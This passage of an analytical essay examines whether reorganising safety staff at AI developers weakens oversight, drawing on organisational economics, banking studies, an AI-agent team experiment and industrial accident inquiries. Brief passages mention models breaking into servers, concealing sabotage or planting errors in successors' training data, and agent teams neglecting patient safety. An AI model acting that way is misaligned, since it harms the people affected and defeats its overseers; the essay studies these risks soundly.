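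They offer a partial way to tell learning from drift. A company's safety policies should change after new safety information if it is learning, and after competitive events if it is drifting. One can apply the same test to reorganisations. Microsoft's vice-president spoke of pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers when he broke up the ethics team, and Mark Chen cited shorter release cycles in his memo on the OpenAI merger. Both moves look like responses to competition. Anthropic moved engineers into security in the year its models broke into other companies' servers, which looks more like learning. But executives' stated reasons are weak evidence, and it would take many more moves than these to show a pattern.

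The concept is also only indirectly about reorganisations. NASA's drift lasted nearly a decade and didn't depend on a change of structure. The concept gives good reason to worry that safety staff who have worked for years beside the people they assess may stop noticing what a newcomer would find alarming, but it doesn't show that moving them starts the drift. A move could even bring in people who would notice these problems, although NASA's experience with changing personnel suggests that this wouldn't help for long.

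### Who decides in practice

People with the right to decide often depend on others for information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their theory, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because choosing without information could turn out worse.

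The subordinate's real authority is the chance that the boss is uninformed multiplied by the chance that the subordinate is informed. If the boss looks properly into two decisions out of ten, and the subordinate is informed about nine out of ten, the subordinate effectively makes 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions, although the boss could overrule any of them.

Safety staff can have more or less power than the rules suggest, depending on who knows the models best. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but if Sam Altman has no time to study a model, its recommendation may decide the matter. If a reorganisation cuts safety staff off from the models, however, the developers will know more than they do. A safety department could then gain the formal right to stop a launch but in practice only approve what the developers tell it. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside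 members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they first get involved when it arrives.

Deadlines give more power to whoever is proposing something. In the theory, a boss with less time checks proposals less carefully, and sometimes her best choice is to approve them without checking. Much the same is true of a boss with too many subordinates. At an AI developer the proposal is normally to launch, so shorter release cycles shift real authority to the people who want the launch, even if the company's rules stay the same.

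The theory also bears on whether staff pass on what they know. A subordinate who shares information with his boss may get a decision that suits them both, but he loses the chance to get his own way. He gains more than he loses if their aims are close, but does better by keeping quiet if they are far apart. A subordinate whom the boss can't overrule has no such reason for silence. Integration could therefore make evaluators' reports franker under a vice-president who shares their concerns and more guarded under one who mainly wants to launch. Fear of dismissal would also make reports more guarded. After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Colleagues who don't believe that promise will probably report less.

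Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates put less effort into gathering information when they expect their boss to overrule them, and more when the decision is theirs. The authority to hold a release may therefore give evaluators more reason to run extra tests, as well as making the company act on what they find.

The theory has limits here because Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms choosing among projects, where the subordinate favours options that benefit him. An evaluator who thinks a model could help kill people may investigate and speak up whatever her boss prefers. Aghion and Tirole also admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest, among other measures, counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate, with a correction for subordinates who stop proposing things they expect to be rejected. If an AI developer never overrules its safety staff, it may be following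 their advice, or they may have learned from it not to object.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation helps to weigh these effects. Let d be the chance that safety staff find the danger in a dangerous release, e the chance that they pass the finding up to whoever decides, and h the chance that the decision-maker heeds it. The company stops the release only if all three happen, so the chance of stopping it is d × e × h. The figures below are invented to show how the parts interact, and nobody has measured the real values at an AI developer.

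| Arrangement | Found (d) | Passed up (e) | Heeded (h) | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Integrated team | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Integrated team with a separate escalation route | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

The independent team misses half the dangers because it sees less of the model, but it reports nearly everything it finds, and executives usually listen. The integrated team finds far more but does worse overall, because its findings have to get past managers who want to launch.

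Integration alone does better only if it more than doubles d, the share of dangers found, because e × h is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) for the integrated team and 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) for the independent team. That is impossible if the independent team already finds half of the dangers. If the independent team found only 30%, the integrated team would need to find more than 60%. At 80%, its d × e × h would be 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the independent team.

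The ranking of the first two rows is fragile. If the integrated team's e and h were both 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would stop 39% of dangerous releases, more than the independent team. A vice-president who listens a little better would be enough to reverse the result, so the table is not an argument against integration in general.

The third row's estimate is more robust. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside checkers can work inside a company's building and still be independent if the company neither pays them nor manages them. An escalation route gives employees some of the same independence. It may not work as well as the table assumes, because staff who use it still have to work with their managers afterward. But even if it raised e only to 0.75 and h only to 0.7, the team would stop 42% of dangerous releases. The route also has to reach someone who can act, and *Evaluating AI Providers'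 Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean technology company, scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for AI risk. An independent team with much better access to the models would stop the same 58% as in the third row, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either change.

This comparison also leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is that integrated staff can fix a problem before anyone proposes a release. Of 100 dangers, the integrated team in the table finds 80. Suppose engineers fix 20 of those on the spot and the other 60 go up through the managers. The company then averts 20 + 60 × 0.36, or about 42, against 36 with the independent team. The two arrangements break even at about 11 fixes. This is the best argument for integration without an escalation route, but it depends on how often such fixes happen,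 which outsiders can't see.

The steps also depend on one another. Multiplying them is correct if e counts only dangers that staff have found and h counts only those they have reported to executives. But then one can't assume that h stays the same when d rises. The extra dangers that a well-placed team finds are likely to be subtle ones with weaker evidence, and executives will heed those less often. If they heeded only 40% of the 30 extra dangers in the third row, the company would stop about 47 out of 100 instead of 58. A low h can also lower d and e, because evaluators who expect executives to ignore them will look less hard and report less.

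The table doesn't count false alarms, so a team that objected to every launch would look excellent in it. Suppose 5 in 100 planned releases are dangerous, and evaluators find half of those but also wrongly object to a tenth of the safe ones. They will raise about four false alarms for every real one, and executives who keep hearing false alarms will start to discount the evaluators' warnings. Access to the models could help, because staff who understand a strange result are less likely to mistake it for a danger.

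There is little evidence from companies to replace the invented numbers. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that the client didn't implement. Having a recommendation ignored is therefore common among auditors, but the survey doesn't give a value for h, since a single ignored recommendation is enough to put someone in the 80%. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number would include launches that went ahead with fewer users or stronger filters, which the calculation counts as failures to stop a launch.

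## Is there measured evidence that reporting lines matter?

No controlled study of reporting lines at AI developers seems to exist, and one would be hard to run. There are only a dozen or so companies to compare, and none publishes how often it overrules its safety staff. Accident investigations can trace how a reorganisation contributed to one disaster, but they provide little information about companies that made the same change and had no disaster.

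The nearest measured evidence comes from banking. Hundreds of American banks entered the 2007 financial crisis with different arrangements for their risk staff, and many had described those arrangements in public filings. A bank's chief risk officer has a job a little like that of a head of safety at an AI developer. The officer works out how much the bank could lose and tries to restrain colleagues whose bonuses depend on taking more risk.

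### Banks whose risk officer answered to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested the effect of reporting lines directly, by comparing how banks had organised their risk staff in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The study had general data on 372 banks but data on reporting lines for only 85, mostly large ones. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these 85 banks and to the chief executive at six.

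The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value. In a regression that controlled for factors such as size, capital and type of business, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. For an otherwise average bank, that is roughly the difference between losing 2% and losing 54%. Profits over the two crisis years, as a share of the bank's equity at the end of 2006, were about 10 points higher in the first group and 17 points lower in the second.

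The reporting line alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The result rests on 13 banks, so one or two unusual ones could change it a lot. The comparison group is also mixed, because at least 20 of the other banks had a risk officer on the executive board whom the study recorded as reporting to neither the board nor the chief executive.

The other findings are a reason not to rely on counting job titles. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board had no better share returns than banks without one. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met more than about six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better either, and in some regressions did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholder wealth before the crisis by taking risks that later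 turned out badly. If so, access to the board helps only when the directors want to hear about risk.

Share returns are also an imperfect measure of safety because they reflect only what shareholders lose. An AI developer could release a model that seriously harms other people and lose very little of its own value.

### Risk managers with rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked a broader question, whether banks with stronger risk managers ran less risk. They scored 72 large American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six measures concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether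 the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

The researchers then looked at each bank's tail risk, its exposure to rare but large losses. They measured this as the average fall in the bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) had 5% to 13% less tail risk the following year, depending on the method. At the upper end, the average fall on those days would be about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. This effect is far smaller than the one Aebi and colleagues found, and more believable.

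During the crisis, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, better returns and about 11% less tail risk. They also appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but that result disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fact that the largest banks held disproportionately many. So it's unclear whether the risk managers had kept their banks out of the most dangerous market.

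The index measures the risk officer's standing and doesn't include the reporting line. A reorganisation can change that standing without changing the formal chain of command. A company that replaces a vice-president with an interim head two levels down lowers the post's standing, whatever the new organisation chart looks like.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied lenders who made subprime mortgages to sell them on. Such a lender has less reason to check whether the borrower can pay, since somebody else will bear the loss. They found that strong risk management departments partly offset this weaker incentive. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured a department's strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives, and lenders with a higher share had lower default rates on the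 mortgages they made.

A loan resembles a model release more than a share price does, because someone approves it on a particular day and it later turns out well or badly. A product executive whose bonus depends on the launch, and who won't bear most of the harm if the model is dangerous, is also in something like the position of a lender who has already found a buyer for the loan. But pay share, like the index, measures standing, not who reports to whom.

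### Did cautious banks choose strong risk managers?

None of these results separates the effect of a strong risk officer from the effect of cautious owners. Suppose a bank's owners dislike risk, so they hire a respected risk officer, have her report to the board, and also buy few subprime mortgages. The bank survives the crisis, but it would have survived with a weak risk officer too, because it held few subprime mortgages. A study comparing it with a reckless bank would wrongly attribute the difference to the officer.

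Aebi and colleagues deal with part of the problem. They used arrangements from 2006, so the crisis that followed can't have caused them. They also controlled for how each bank fared in the 1998 financial crisis, a rough guide to its long-standing appetite for risk, and the result for reporting lines held among the 75 banks old enough to include. They acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that pushes some banks towards a strong risk officer for reasons unrelated to their own caution. Without one, they couldn't fully separate the officer's effect from the bank's caution.

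Ellul and Yerramilli took the problem more seriously, and some of their evidence shows that it is real. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade. They also didn't strengthen it more than other banks did, as a bank that had learned from its losses would be expected to do. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that a bank's business model seems to shape both how much risk it takes and how strong its risk managers are.

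They tried several ways around this. First, they compared each bank only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of any permanent trait, including a cautious culture. The link between the index and tail risk survived, and this comparison gave the 13% figure. They also used the average change in the scores of a bank's peers as an instrument, reasoning that a bank may strengthen its risk staff because its rivals have. The instrument is clever but imperfect, since a scare that makes every bank hire risk staff may also make every bank more careful. Finally, they used a method that allows for past risk influencing both current risk and the strength of risk management. They conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't entirely explain the result, but that it is very difficult to separate such changes from the effect of risk management itself.

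Keys and colleagues also had a natural source of variation, but in how easily lenders could sell their loans, not in which lenders had powerful risk managers. Their finding about risk departments could still be due to some lenders being more cautious.

### When the law required a risk officer

The best way to avoid the selection problem is to study banks that had no choice. The 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act and the rules that followed required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied.

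They found no sign that the new committees reduced risk, which they measured mainly by how much a bank's shares moved from day to day. Risk fell after 2010 in both groups, and slightly more at the banks that already had a committee. A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the $10 billion line, also showed no effect from the committees.

The result for risk officers was odder. Risk at banks that had to appoint one rose relative to the other banks, by about 23% of the typical level. This doesn't establish that risk officers make banks riskier, because only four banks had to appoint one, against 19 that already had one. Risk at those 19 had also risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

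This study has the best design of the four for separating cause from selection, but it tests the effect of having a risk officer rather than who the officer reports to. The rules required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but the researchers couldn't tell from company filings whether officers did. One explanation they offer is that some banks created the post and gave it no power.

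Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with discouraging results. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks took on more risk, judged by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. The same could happen at an AI developer if its executives worried less about each launch because they had a safety department.

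The banking studies conflict less than they first appear to. Banks with senior, well-paid risk managers backed by an active committee tended to have lower risk, while merely having the post or the committee mostly wasn't associated with lower risk. The only evidence that the reporting line itself matters comes from the 13 banks in Aebi and colleagues' study. None of the studies separates the chance that risk staff find a danger from the chance that executives heed them, so we can't use them to set values for the *d* × *e* × *h* calculation in the previous section.

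### Protecting the head of risk from removal

European lawmakers also wrote rules after the crisis, and one of them protects the head of risk personally as well as the position. Under Article 76(5) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, as adopted in 2013, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, meaning the directors who oversee the executives. A chief executive who wants to remove a head of risk for raising objections therefore has to justify the removal to those directors.

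The rule strengthens job and resource security, one of the five links between safety staff and a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such protection, since its members need management to reappoint them. But the European rule covers only one person, the head of risk. On its face, it wouldn't stop executives from transferring half of her staff, which is closer to what Google and Microsoft did with their teams. The banking studies don't show whether the rule works, because they examined American banks.

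### An experiment with teams of AI agents

One recent experiment varied who was responsible for safety while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real company. Its subjects were AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. By design, the agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which to favour. The researchers ran each version about 30 times.

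Teams usually did worse on safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. But the size of the gap was hard to predict. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team was only 3 points worse.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the agents' transcripts. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the harm if they discovered it. Each agent kept to its own part of the job. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. A company that splits up a safety team risks the same problem.

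On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. The most effective single change was to designate one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and permission to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, roughly back to the level of a single agent, though the results were weaker on two of the models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent.

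A third task bears more directly on independence. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and one version added an ethics lead who had authority over the team but was outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. However, another Claude model did the scoring, and most of the newer models had shown smaller gaps to begin with.

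The experiment is an analogue, not evidence about human companies. The agents had no careers to protect and no manager who would hold an objection against them at the next pay review, and such pressures are much of what reporting lines are supposed to affect. The experiment does suggest looking at whether one person in a company has both the duty to check the whole system and the power to change it. But an agent with permission to change any file apparently uses it, whereas a human safety lead might hesitate to change a senior colleague's work the week before a launch.

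## Which accidents followed a reorganisation?

The banking studies compare many companies but can't show how a change of structure leads to harm. An accident inquiry usually covers one case, but its investigators can question witnesses, read internal memos and trace a decision from head office to the accident. In the four accidents below, official investigators treated a reorganisation as part of the explanation.

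| Accident | Deaths | Main change | Time from change to accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickson & Welch chemical works, England, 1992 | 5 | Company abolished its plant managers | 13 months |
| Esso gas plant, Longford, Australia, 1998 | 2 | Esso moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne | About 6 years |
| BP refinery, Texas City, United States, 2005 | 15 | A merger broke up the central safety organisation | About 6 years |
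| RAF Nimrod XV230, Afghanistan, 2006 | 14 | Defence ministry merged its logistics branches and cut costs | 6 to 8 years |

### Hickson and Welch

Hickson & Welch made organic chemicals at Castleford in northern England. Most of its plants used to have two managers each, a chemist and a chemical engineer, who ran a small production team and knew the equipment well. In August 1991 the company abolished the post of plant manager. Five area managers each took over production and maintenance for a whole section of the site. The manager of the nitrotoluenes area had more than 70 people under him. Senior operatives became team leaders and replaced the supervisors. That change reached his area on 7 September 1992, two weeks before the fire.

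On 21 September he had staff clean out a distillation vessel that nobody had opened for cleaning in 30 years. Sludge about 34 centimetres deep lay at the bottom. He told staff to soften it with steam and keep the temperature below 90°C, but the steam pipes were at about 180°C and the thermometer sat above the sludge, so it measured only the air inside the vessel. Nobody analysed the sludge, which contained compounds that can explode when heated. The area manager thought it was harmless tar. After about three hours of heating, a jet of flame shot out of the vessel, tore through a control building and hit an office block 55 metres away. Four people in the control building and one in the office block died.

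*The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994), a report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes how the new structure affected the job. The area manager had several other problems that day and one of his assistants was on holiday, so the new team leaders took on most of the work. One of them issued the permits after ten years away from that plant and without refresher training on it. He wrote three permits for removing the vessel's lid and sealing a pipe, but none mentioned raking out the sludge. Area managers had already complained to senior management about their workload, and they were missing their safety inspection targets because they had no time.

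Still, the accident could easily have happened under the old structure. The sludge had been building up since a process change in 1988, three years before the reorganisation. The area manager had worked at the factory for more than 30 years and had previously been manager of this plant. If the company had left him in that post, he might have made the same decision, with the same false belief about the sludge. But he would have had fewer other duties, and probably a colleague working with him who could have questioned the decision. The reorganisation therefore probably made the mistake more likely, but it's hard to say more than that.

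The regulator's 1994 report concluded that a thorough hazard assessment of the cleaning job could have prevented the accident, and listed the workload of restructured staff as only one of nine lessons. The inquest jury didn't include the reorganisation among its 13 contributory factors, although one of them, "lack of communication between operatives and management", may be related. Later summaries link the accident to the reorganisation more strongly. The Health and Safety Executive's *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a guidance sheet for employers, says inexperienced team leaders reporting to an overworked manager had organised the cleaning "because of a recent company reorganisation". Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, a web page on safety and human behaviour, calls the reorganisation an indirect cause. Both are fair readings of the report, but the best reason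 to doubt them is the area manager's long experience of the plant, which neither mentions.

### Longford

Esso's gas plant at Longford, about 200 kilometres east of Melbourne, supplied the state of Victoria. In 1992 the company moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne. Clarke (2000) reports in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* that over the next five years Esso also changed the jobs of operators and maintenance staff and gave operators more of the troubleshooting. By 1998 the plant ran on 12-hour shifts, each with one supervisor, and engineers supported it from Melbourne.

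On 25 September 1998 a fault stopped the flow of hot oil through a heat exchanger, a vessel that warms one fluid with another. The steel became extremely cold, which can make steel brittle. When hot oil flowed back in, the vessel cracked, and the escaping vapour caught fire and exploded. The accident killed two Esso employees and injured eight others. According to Kenney, Boult and Pitblado's *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, the state lost its natural gas supplies for between 9 and 19 days.

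Victoria set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. It found that Esso's rules on management of change required a risk assessment before the engineers moved, and that Esso never carried one out. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), an outlet very hostile to the company, quotes this finding. The Commission also found that phone calls and site visits hadn't replaced the informal conversations in which operators learned from engineers and engineers learned how the plant was behaving.

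The Commission, however, concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the knowledge to deal with what happened that day, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. The two findings are consistent, because on-site engineers were one source of that knowledge. Operators could still phone Melbourne, but they had no reason to call if they didn't know that cold steel can shatter.

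Another explanation, unrelated to the move, is that Esso had never carried out a hazard and operability study on the plant, even when the engineers were on site. In such a study, specialists go through the equipment piece by piece and ask what could go wrong. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) described an internal report by Esso's parent company, which concluded that a study might have identified the danger from very cold liquids. But the plant was in trouble for hours that morning, so an engineer in the building would have had time to notice a vessel covered in ice and tell people to leave it alone.

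The relocation seems to have mattered more here than the restructuring did at Hickson & Welch. The Commission criticised the missing assessment but did not treat the move as the main cause, which seems about right. Nobody knows what an assessment would have concluded. Reviewers in 1992 might have approved the move on condition that the engineers visited the site and answered phone calls, and the engineers did both.

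A move like this can also do harm slowly. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, reported in a review that the plant had developed performance problems after the change to centralised engineering and that nobody challenged them. This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA's seals, except that at Longford the people most likely to recognise a fault as unusual were 200 kilometres away.

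### Texas City

BP acquired its Texas City refinery in 1999 when it merged with the previous owner, Amoco. At Amoco, a senior vice-president had managed safety, and a corporate group wrote standards for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP divided this work among its business units and replaced parts of the central organisation with voluntary groups that mostly shared good practice. From 2001 to 2004, the refinery's process safety staff belonged to a department that served several sites and didn't report to the head of the refinery. The refinery also had nine managers in the years after 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

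On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Faulty instruments hid the rising level. The liquid escaped through safety valves into a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and sprayed into the open air. The resulting vapour cloud ignited, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people. BP had placed the trailers as close as 37 metres to the stack.

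The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the effects of the merger mostly through spending and management attention. In 1999, BP's leaders told refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City cut maintenance staff, inspectors and training courses. The process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, whose duties included overseeing reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 technical changes a year. Each layer of management condensed the safety reports from the layer below. The 2004 safety report that reached the chief executive praised progress and left out three major incidents at Texas City in which three people had died.

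BP also hired an outside panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker. According to the Board, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP's structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence on strategic decisions at its American refineries. CBS News reported that the panel also said BP had mistaken its falling personal injury rate for a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average. Trips and cuts are far more common than explosions, so a site can greatly reduce its injury rate while its tanks and pipes decay.

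BP's local rules required a safety review of changes to staffing and organisation, but managers discussed the merger's changes only informally. The Board says that if BP had reviewed the changes to personnel, policy and organisation, the disaster "would have been less likely to occur". The Board's own evidence makes even this cautious claim uncertain.

One reason is that the refinery was in decline long before BP took over. Capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and total maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, so most of these cuts happened under Amoco, which still had its central safety organisation. The vent stack dated from the 1950s, and Amoco had considered removing such stacks in the early 1990s but kept this one.

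A review might also have changed nothing. BP did carry out a review before it gave control-room operators extra duties, but it did not act effectively on the findings. A study BP ordered in 2002 had already warned London executives of a potential major accident and recommended safety reviews for changes to people and organisation. Even so, BP's leaders were unwilling to spend money on reducing the danger.

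BP's other American refineries provide a rough comparison. BP had five refineries in the country by 2000, four of them acquired through mergers, and gave them all the same decentralised safety system. Only Texas City had an explosion on this scale, so the merger can't be the whole explanation. All five were also told to cut their budgets by 25%, but one refinery's leader judged the cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, while Texas City came close to meeting the target. Given the state of the Texas City refinery, a serious accident there seems likely even without the merger. The merger's main effect was probably to remove people who might have argued for repairs at a high enough level to get them.

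### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out how an aircraft with that fault had been allowed to fly, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

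Of the four investigators, Haddon-Cave gives reorganisation the largest role. After a major British defence review in 1998, the Ministry of Defence merged the three services' separate logistics branches into one, which had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Responsibility for keeping aircraft safe to fly moved away from senior engineers, whose whole job it was, and towards project teams that also answered for budgets and delivery. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious engineers had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but that by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget instead. Haddon-Cave described 1998 to 2006 as a period of "organisational trauma" and concluded that the cuts and restructuring had weakened the system for overseeing airworthiness and distracted people from it.

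The safety control that was lost was the Nimrod's safety case. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It should have identified the fuel and the hot duct as a fire risk. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% unclassified, and the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The project team's leader gave the work to a relatively junior manager and did not supervise it properly. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

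That finding is convincing, because anyone who examined that part of the aircraft carefully would have had a good chance of noticing the duct. The evidence that the reorganisation caused the bad safety case is weaker. The old system, with its powerful chief engineers, had for years missed the design flaws, which dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. It had also never produced a safety case for this aircraft. And Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, which implies that others in the same posts under the same pressure could have done the work properly.

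So the reorganisation did not create the danger, and a better-run team might have caught it despite the cuts. But there were many chances to catch it. In 2004, for example, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call. An organisation with senior engineers who focused almost entirely on airworthiness would surely have been more likely to respond to at least one of these warnings.

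### Why four cases can't settle the question

The four accidents are on this list because an inquiry linked each of them to a reorganisation. They therefore can't show how often reorganisations lead to accidents, since nobody holds a public inquiry into a company that reorganised without an accident.

Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous plants, 600 of which have reorganised in the past six years, and 10 of the 1,000 have a disaster. We would expect about 6 of the 10 disasters to happen at reorganised plants if reorganising has no effect on risk, and 7.5 if it doubles the risk. Someone who studied only the disasters would find it almost impossible to tell these two cases apart. They would also need to know how many plants reorganised without a disaster, which no accident inquiry is set up to count.

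The Chemical Safety Board cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of American chemical companies covered organisational change in their procedures for managing change. Reorganisations were probably common, so many of the other companies must have restructured without a review, and few of them had an explosion.

Troubled companies may also reorganise more. A refinery that is losing money gets new managers, a new structure and less maintenance all at once, so when an accident happens, the new structure seems to have caused it. The banking studies were hard to interpret for much the same reason.

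The inquiries aren't fully independent either. The Chemical Safety Board says it modelled its investigation on the Columbia space shuttle inquiry, which had looked for organisational causes. Haddon-Cave compared the loss of the Nimrod with the two shuttle losses and with Texas City. Investigators who expect to find organisational causes will usually find some, because any large organisation has recently changed something.

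The inquiries do establish how a reorganisation can remove a safeguard. The engineers left Longford, and the three deaths dropped out of the report to BP's chief executive. These findings don't depend on the accident rate. They are good evidence of what to look for in a planned move, but we can learn little from them about how much the move will matter.

### How close is the comparison with AI developers?

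Google's 2026 transfer of about 90 people out of DeepMind is the closest parallel to Longford. Both companies moved specialists away from the people who ran the hazardous system, and both could say that the specialists were still available. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators can test a model remotely, whereas an engineer in Melbourne can't see ice on a pipe at Longford. But both would lose informal conversations with the people running the system.

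Expertise probably goes out of date faster in AI. An engineer who left Longford in 1992 would still have understood most of the equipment in 1998. But AI companies change their training methods every few months, so an evaluator who spends a year away from model development may have to learn how the newest models work almost from scratch. AI developers can also restore lost expertise faster, at least in principle, by giving evaluators access to model development again.

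At Hickson & Welch, staff filled in one permit for the lid and another for the pipe, but neither covered the dangerous part of the job. A similar gap could appear at OpenAI, which confirmed in 2026 that it has separate leads for hacking, biology and AI self-improvement, if each lead signs off only their own part of a launch. OpenAI says Saachi Jain oversees all three, which should reduce that risk. But the area manager at Hickson & Welch's Castleford site also oversaw everything, and with several other problems to deal with that day, he left most of the cleaning job to his new team leaders. A company should therefore check what else a person has to do before putting safety work under them.

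The share of forbidden requests a model refuses may be comparable to Texas City's injury rate. It is easy to measure and often improves from one model to the next, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would conceal sabotage. Executives who relied on it could repeat BP's mistake, though there is no evidence that any developer's executives rely on it alone.

Refineries and AI developers differ in an important way in how soon they find out about their mistakes. Refineries have warning signs, though companies can ignore them. Texas City had more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. AI developers learn quickly about some failures, such as a trick that gets past a filter, because users publish them within days. Other harms could take years to appear or never be traced to a particular model, for instance if a model planted subtle errors in the training data of its successors. Someone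 who used a model's help to make a pathogen would also have good reason to hide it.

Three of the four organisations went six years or more between the reorganisation and the accident, even though they could check pipes and gauges for warning signs. An AI developer that moved its evaluators in July and had no disaster by December would have learned very little about whether the move was safe. It would probably also reorganise again before it found out, and then nobody could tell which change was responsible for the outcome.

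The four accidents differ most from an AI release in the decision that went wrong. At Castleford, Longford and Texas City, the danger built up during ordinary operations, and nobody held a formal meeting to decide whether to launch something over an engineer's objection. These cases are therefore most relevant to how a developer trains, tests and uses its models internally. The shuttle Challenger is a closer match for a model's release, because its engineers did object to the launch.

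## What happened when aerospace engineers lost their hold on launch decisions?

On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against flying. A senior NASA engineer said he would not fly against the company's advice. Within about an hour, the company reversed its position. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

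### The Challenger teleconference

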